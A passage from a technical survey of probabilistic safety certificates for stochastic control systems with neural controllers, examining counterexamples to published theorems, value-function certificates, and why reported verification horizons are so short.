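A random walk on 0, 1, 2, ... is a counterexample. It moves up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.9, but stays put at 0 instead of moving down. With V = x and M = L = Δ = δ = 1, every condition holds for the target {0, 1, 2}. Yet the walk keeps returning to 3, and in the long run it spends one step in 729 outside the target. The proof correctly bounds the probability of leaving the target before V next falls to M or below, but then applies this bound to all later time. The certificate does show that the system always returns to the target.

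In 2023, Oswin So, Andrew Clark and Chuchu Fan refuted another such claim, a 2021 theorem about continuous-time barrier functions h that are positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. According to the theorem, a controller keeps the system safe with probability 1 if the expected rate of change of h is never too negative compared with h.

Keeping the expected rate of change of a safety function h above −h does not guarantee safety for all time. Suppose that, in a continuous-time system similar to the running example, the state drifts back to zero at rate −x and receives constant noise of size 0.5. For h = 1 − x², the expected rate of change is 2x² − 0.25, which is always above −h and is strongly positive at the edge of the safe region, x = ±1. But the noise is as strong at the edge as elsewhere, so it eventually carries the state across. Functions that grow without limit towards the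 edge can give the guarantee, but the control force may then have to grow without limit too, which no real motor can provide.

### When does a certificate exist?

A valid certificate for staying in a target must also not rise in expectation inside the target. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind, which requires an invariant set containing all initial states and a non-negative function W on that set. The expected value of W must fall by at least ε per step outside the target and must not rise inside it. The expected number of steps outside the target is then at most W(x_0)/ε, so the system leaves the target only finitely often.

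Reinforcement learning can supply such a function. It trains controllers using a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state, with rewards k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k for some γ below 1. Suppose the reward is 1 per step once the system is in a part of the target that it will never leave, and 0 before that. The highest possible value is then 1/(1 − γ). Abate and colleagues prove that 1/(1 − γ) minus the value function is a valid W if the expected time to reach the rewarded states has a fixed upper limit.

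In one example, the state starts at 100 and halves at every step, with uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1. After seven steps it is between −1 and 1 and can never leave that range. With γ = 0.99, W is 6.8 at the start, close to the seven steps it takes to enter that range. Defining the reward requires knowing which states the system will never leave, and finding them is often the hard part of the problem. A second reward design can be defined from the specification alone, but it also requires a limit on the expected number of steps outside the target.

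The tests use a 20 × 20 maze in which a quarter-turn slip to either side happens with probability 1/6. For each of eight specifications, the method produced a valid certificate for a controller that succeeds with probability 1 and rejected a certificate for a controller that doesn't. One controller in the second group succeeds with probability 83%, but the method can't certify it because the theory covers only properties that hold with probability 1. Abate and colleagues leave tests on continuous state spaces, where the value function would itself be a neural network, to future work.

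A proof rule is complete if a certificate exists whenever the property is true. The barrier conditions with β = 0 are complete for infinite-time safety because the function that assigns to each state its true probability of ever failing satisfies all of them. Ville's inequality then gives a bound equal to that probability. Xue, Wang and Ong refer to recent barrier conditions that are necessary and sufficient for safety and reach-avoid properties. For broader long-run requirements, Abate and colleagues cite complete rules for systems with countably many states.

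A complete rule may still require a certificate that a network cannot represent. With the noise cut off at ±0.5, the exact failure probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the safe set, and no continuous barrier can replace it. Rules that require the certificate to fall by a fixed ε per step also cannot prove some true properties. A fair random walk on the integers reaches zero with probability 1 from any starting point, but its expected time to get there is infinite. A certificate that falls by ε per step would imply a finite expected time, so none exists for this walk.

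## What horizons do published studies report, and why are they short?

Five studies that verify systems that contain neural networks, or use networks as certificates, report finite horizons of 1 to 20 steps. Earlier sections introduced three of them. The other two, both by Bacci and Parker, build finite abstractions of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers machines that sometimes carry out an action twice by mistake. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers controllers that choose their actions at random, with probabilities computed by a network.

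The table gives the best certified safety probability for each system. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Study | System (state variables) | Randomness | Method | T | Control period | Time covered | Certified safety | Simulated or calculated safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker, 2020 | Pendulum (2), cart-pole (4) | Repeated actions | Abstraction | 7 | – | – | Varies by starting region | – |
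| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Bouncing ball (2) | Random policy | Interval abstraction | 20 | – | – | 1 | – |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Cruise control (4) | Random policy | Interval abstraction | 7 | – | Under 0.84 s (inferred) | 0.969 | – |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Pendulum (2) | Random policy | Interval abstraction | 6 | – | – | 0.943 | – |
| Mazouz and colleagues, 2022 | Neural pendulum (2) | Normal | Polynomial barrier | 1 (inferred) | – | – | 0.995 | – |
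| Mazouz and colleagues, 2022 | Neural model of the Husky robot (4) | Normal | Polynomial barrier | 1 (inferred) | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.539 | – |
| Mathiesen and colleagues, 2022 | Dubins car (3) | Normal, heading only | Neural barrier | 10 | 0.1 s | 1 s | 0.870 | 1 (calculated) |
| Mazouz and colleagues, 2024 | Linear, no obstacles (2) | Normal | Piecewise barrier | 10 | – | – | 0.999 | 0.9998 (calculated) |
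| Mazouz and colleagues, 2024 | Neural pendulum (2) | Normal | Piecewise barrier | 10 | – | – | 1.00 | – |
| Mazouz and colleagues, 2024 | Unicycle (4) | Normal | Piecewise barrier | 10 | 0.01 s | 0.1 s | 0.998 | – |
| Mazouz and colleagues, 2024 | Quadrotor, no obstacles (6) | Normal | Piecewise barrier | 10 | 0.01 s | 0.1 s | 0.912 | – |
| Mazouz and colleagues, 2024 | Quadrotor (8) | Normal | Piecewise barrier | 10 | 0.01 s (assumed) | 0.1 s | 0.560 | About 0.95, horizon not given |

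Where the control period is known, the guarantees cover horizons of 0.1 to 1 s. The unicycle and the six-variable quadrotor are certified for 0.1 s, but the paper's simulations of them run for 10 s.

### Horizons that have to be worked out

Mazouz and colleagues give no horizon for their 2022 results, but the certified probability of 0.468 for one pendulum network is possible only with T = 1. Its β is 0.531, so at T = 2, βT alone would exceed 1 and the certified probability would be zero. Every other non-zero result for the original networks is also too high for T = 2.

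The best pendulum result, 0.995, has a β of 0.005. The same certificate would guarantee a safety probability of about 95% at T = 10 but give no guarantee at T = 200. A certificate optimised for 200 steps might do better, because allowing a higher η could lower β.

The 2024 paper sets T = 10 for every system, but two of its unicycle results are inconsistent with that horizon. The best one pairs β = 0.0021 with a safety probability of 0.998, although that β allows at most 0.979 over ten steps. Either the 0.998 refers to a single step or the printed β is ten times too large. A misprint seems more likely, because the same table pairs a β of 0.53 with a safety probability of 0.928 for a neural barrier, which is inconsistent with any horizon, even a single step.

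For the cruise controller, physics limits how long the seven steps can last. The car in front drives at a constant 28 m/s. The controlled car may start 3 m behind it at 32 m/s and can brake at only 1 m/s², so even with constant braking it hits the car in front after 0.84 s. Bacci and Parker prove a failure probability of at most 3.1% over seven steps, so those steps must last less than 0.84 s in total. A slightly longer horizon would have raised the true worst-case failure probability to 100%, whatever the proof method.

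### Do the bounds run out?

Horizons may be short because the bounds soon become vacuous. None of these papers gives this reason for choosing T, but the published values of β show where it could apply.

| System | β | Bound reaches 1 at about | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky, 4 variables (2022) | 0.347 | T = 3 | 0.3 s |
| Quadrotor, 8 variables | 0.044 | T = 23 | 0.23 s |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables, no obstacles | 0.0088 | T = 114 | 1.1 s |
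| Linear system with two obstacles | 0.0062 | T = 161 | – |
| Neural pendulum (2022) | 0.005 | T = 200 | – |
| Linear system without obstacles | 0.000081 | T = 12,300 | – |
| Neural pendulum (2024) | 0.000001 | T = 1,000,000 | – |

For the Husky, the guaranteed safety probability would have been zero at ten steps. The eight-variable quadrotor's guarantee is useful at T = 10 but not at T = 23. Vacuous bounds cannot explain the short horizons in the last two rows, because those certificates would still be informative at T = 1,000.

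The linear system without obstacles is close to the running example. Each of its two state variables follows x' = 0.5x + v, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The system's long-run hazard is about 0.000022 per step, so the certified β is less than four times too high. At T = 1,000, the certificate bounds the failure probability at about 8%, and the true value is about 2%.

Mazouz and colleagues also test this system with two small square obstacles, where the bound's growth is mostly an artefact of the proof. From the riskiest starting state, the chance of hitting an obstacle at the first step is 0.73%. After that, the state has moved towards the centre and is very unlikely to come back. The true failure probability is about 0.8% at T = 10 and 1% at T = 100. The certificate adds 0.62% to the bound at every step, which gives 6.2% at T = 10 and 62% at T = 100. With a separate barrier for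 each step, the proof could include the obstacle risk only once.

The Dubins car shows the same problem in an extreme form. Mathiesen and colleagues start it 0.95 units from the nearest unsafe position. It moves 0.1 units per step, and the noise affects only its heading. The first step is parallel to the nearest edge of the safe region, so the car can get at most 0.9 units closer to that edge in ten steps. It therefore cannot reach an unsafe position by T = 10, whatever the noise. Its heading has about a 5% chance of leaving its own permitted range, but such an exit does not count as a failure in the certificate. The certified 13% failure probability is therefore all slack. The car's steering is constant, so none of this slack comes from a neural controller.

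### Does the computation take too long?

Zhi and colleagues argue for barrier certificates partly by noting that an abstraction can take up to 50 minutes for just seven steps. Their source, Bacci and Parker's 2020 study, does report roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart-pole, both at T = 7. These times are for a prototype run on a four-core desktop computer. Bacci and Parker had trained both controllers in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and they list longer horizons as future work.

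The computation required grows with T because this method adds new regions at each step instead of using a fixed grid. Starting from the initial states, it works out which regions the system can reach next. It splits each region until the controller takes the same action everywhere in a part, then creates a successor region for each possible outcome of that action. The next step splits these new regions in the same way. For the pendulum, the abstraction had about 160,000 states after seven steps, and refining it to tighten the bounds raised the number to about 225,000.

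Bacci and Parker (2022) write that the horizons they show are typically the largest they could check within three hours. Most of the running time goes into building the abstraction, and little into solving it. For the cruise controller, their tightest bound of 3.1% took 152 minutes. When they let the action probabilities vary more within each region, the time fell to 52 minutes but the bound rose to 12%. On the pendulum, attempts at a finer abstraction ran out of time.

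Even here, computing time does not explain the horizon in every row. With a small set of starting states, verifying the bouncing ball at T = 20 took one or two minutes and gave a failure probability of zero. A larger starting set took between 30 and 111 minutes, so the same horizon may have been used for both.

A longer horizon adds almost no computation for barrier certificates, because their conditions do not contain T. They take a lot of computation when the system has many state variables. For the eight-variable quadrotor, the best result was a β of 0.044, which used 128,000 cells and took almost 11 hours to optimise. With about half as many cells, the optimisation took half as long and gave a β of 0.050. At that rate of improvement, reaching the β of 0.001 that a 99% guarantee over ten steps requires is far from feasible.

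### Loose network bounds and strong noise

In the 2022 experiments, Mazouz and colleagues trained several networks to imitate the same controlled pendulum and verified each with linear bounds. With 480 regions, β was 0.005 for one hidden layer, 0.079 for two, 0.211 for three and 0.827 for five. Since the networks imitate the same motion, most of this increase probably comes from the bounds, which get looser with every layer. Some of it may reflect a real loss of safety, because the pendulum left the safe set in a 100-step simulation of the three-layer network.

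Finer partitions reduce β but greatly increase computing time. For the five-layer network, using four times as many regions reduced β from 0.827 to 0.458 and raised the computing time from 0.4 to 6.3 minutes. For a cart-pole network with one hidden layer, the same refinement reduced β from 0.625 to 0.385 and raised the time from 18 minutes to almost four hours.

The quadrotor models are linear and contain no network, so network bounds cannot explain their results. Noise matters more in these models. Mazouz and colleagues require the roll angle to stay within ±0.1 radians and the roll rate within ±0.1 radians per second. The permitted roll rate can change the angle by at most 0.001 radians in a 0.01 s step, whereas the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians per step, ten times as much.

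Even if the controller could always turn the quadrotor back towards level at the full permitted rate, the roll angle would leave its range after about 260 steps (2.6 s) on average. No certificate with a constant β can therefore guarantee more than about 96% over ten steps, so the published 91.2% is fairly close to the best possible result. Most of the growth in this bound comes from the system's specification.

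For the eight-variable quadrotor, the paper compares a certified safety probability of 0.560 with a simulated value of about 0.95. If the noise and the control period are the same as in the six-variable model, the same calculation shows that fewer than 2% of runs could keep the roll angle in range for 10 s, and this model's pitch angle must stay within the same limits too. The 0.95 must then refer to a much shorter run. If it refers to ten steps, the average simulated hazard is about 0.5% per step, and the certified β is nearly nine times as high.

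Mazouz and colleagues say that the noise in their unicycle model represents the error from replacing continuous motion with discrete steps. At an acceleration of 1 unit per second squared, that error is about 0.00005 units of position per step. The noise is 200 times larger, and its standard deviation equals the distance the robot covers in one step at its top permitted speed.

For their plots, Zhi and colleagues set the noise for each system at what they call a "sufficiently large" level and then show how safety declines over a finite horizon. This noise level makes the decline visible, but the curves are little help in estimating how long the same controllers would remain safe with ordinary sensor errors.

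### Habit, short tasks and longer horizons

The horizon T = 10 appears in the 2022 paper by Mathiesen and colleagues, the 2024 paper by Mazouz and colleagues, and Laurenti and Lahijanian's comparison of barriers with abstractions. Luca Laurenti co-wrote all three. The first two give no reason for this choice. It probably persists because using the same horizon makes new methods easy to compare with old ones. This explanation is most plausible for systems whose certificates would remain useful for thousands of steps.

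Task length poorly explains the short horizons in the table. Balancing a pendulum, keeping a safe distance on a road and hovering near a target don't naturally end after ten steps. Short horizons suit tasks such as passing through a door, but even the robot in Kim and colleagues' experiment needed 120 steps, or 6 s.

Proofs can cover much longer finite horizons when they use more of the system's structure. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen's unicycle has a 99.99% guarantee over 500 steps, or 5 s, provided that their estimated Lipschitz constants are correct. Their method avoids adding a term for the worst state to the failure bound at every step, as a barrier with a constant β does. Tran and colleagues checked a neural cruise controller over 50 steps, but without new noise at each step.

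Some published results may already imply guarantees over long horizons. When a network's safety probability was too low, Mazouz and colleagues added a second controller that steers the next state towards the lowest point of the barrier. For the four-variable Husky, this reduced β from 0.347 to 0.000001 and raised the certified safety probability to 0.953. If the reported values are correct, the same certificate would still guarantee a safety probability of about 0.952 after 1,000 steps, or 100 s.

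The value 0.000001 needs checking before anyone relies on it, because it appears for many different systems in both papers and may be a numerical limit of the optimiser rather than the exact drift. The difference between 0.000001 and 0.00001 is irrelevant at T = 1, but over 10,000 steps it changes the bound by nine percentage points. A paper that claimed a bound over such a long horizon would have to show that its solver is accurate enough to distinguish such small values.

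### How to make horizons comparable

Studies should report the control period along with the horizon, because rankings can change when steps are converted to seconds. The Husky's β of 0.347 per step is much larger than the eight-variable quadrotor's 0.044. Per second, however, the bound grows by 3.5 for the Husky and by 4.4 for the quadrotor, if the quadrotor's period is 0.01 s. The noise variance must also be given for the same period, since the same variance per step causes far more disturbance per second at a faster control rate.

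A failure probability certified at one horizon is not enough to predict the bound at another. If a 13% bound at T = 10 came entirely from the initial level η, it would still be 13% at T = 50. If it came entirely from the per-step term β, it would be 65%. Mathiesen and colleagues publish only the combined result for the Dubins car, so readers cannot tell which case is closer. Mazouz and colleagues list β beside the safety probability, so readers who know T can find η by subtraction.

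The clearest way to report a bound is to plot it against T with simulation results on the same axes, as Zhi and colleagues do. But their curves are averages over many starting states, and their exponential lower bound relies on the theorem with the missing condition. A curve for the worst starting state would match the usual definition of safety. If the certificate was optimised separately for each horizon, the paper should say so, because there may be no single certificate that achieves the whole curve.

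The slope of the curve gives an implied hazard, which is β for a linear bound. For other bounds, one can divide the fraction of safety probability lost between two horizons by the number of steps between them, as long as that fraction is small. One can estimate the simulated hazard by stopping each run at its first failure and dividing the number of failures after the start-up phase by the number of steps the runs took after that phase. Comparing the two hazards shows how much of the bound's growth comes from the proof.

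Simulating the running example for 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps would produce about 400 failures in 780,000 steps that began in a safe state. Start-up has little effect over so many steps, so the simulated hazard is about 0.051% per step, with a standard error of about 5% of that value. The barrier x⁸ implies a hazard of 0.78% per step, and the ten-cell interval chain implies 0.15%, about three times the simulated value. With a control period of 0.01 s, the machine fails after about 20 s on average, while the barrier's bound lasts 1.3 s.
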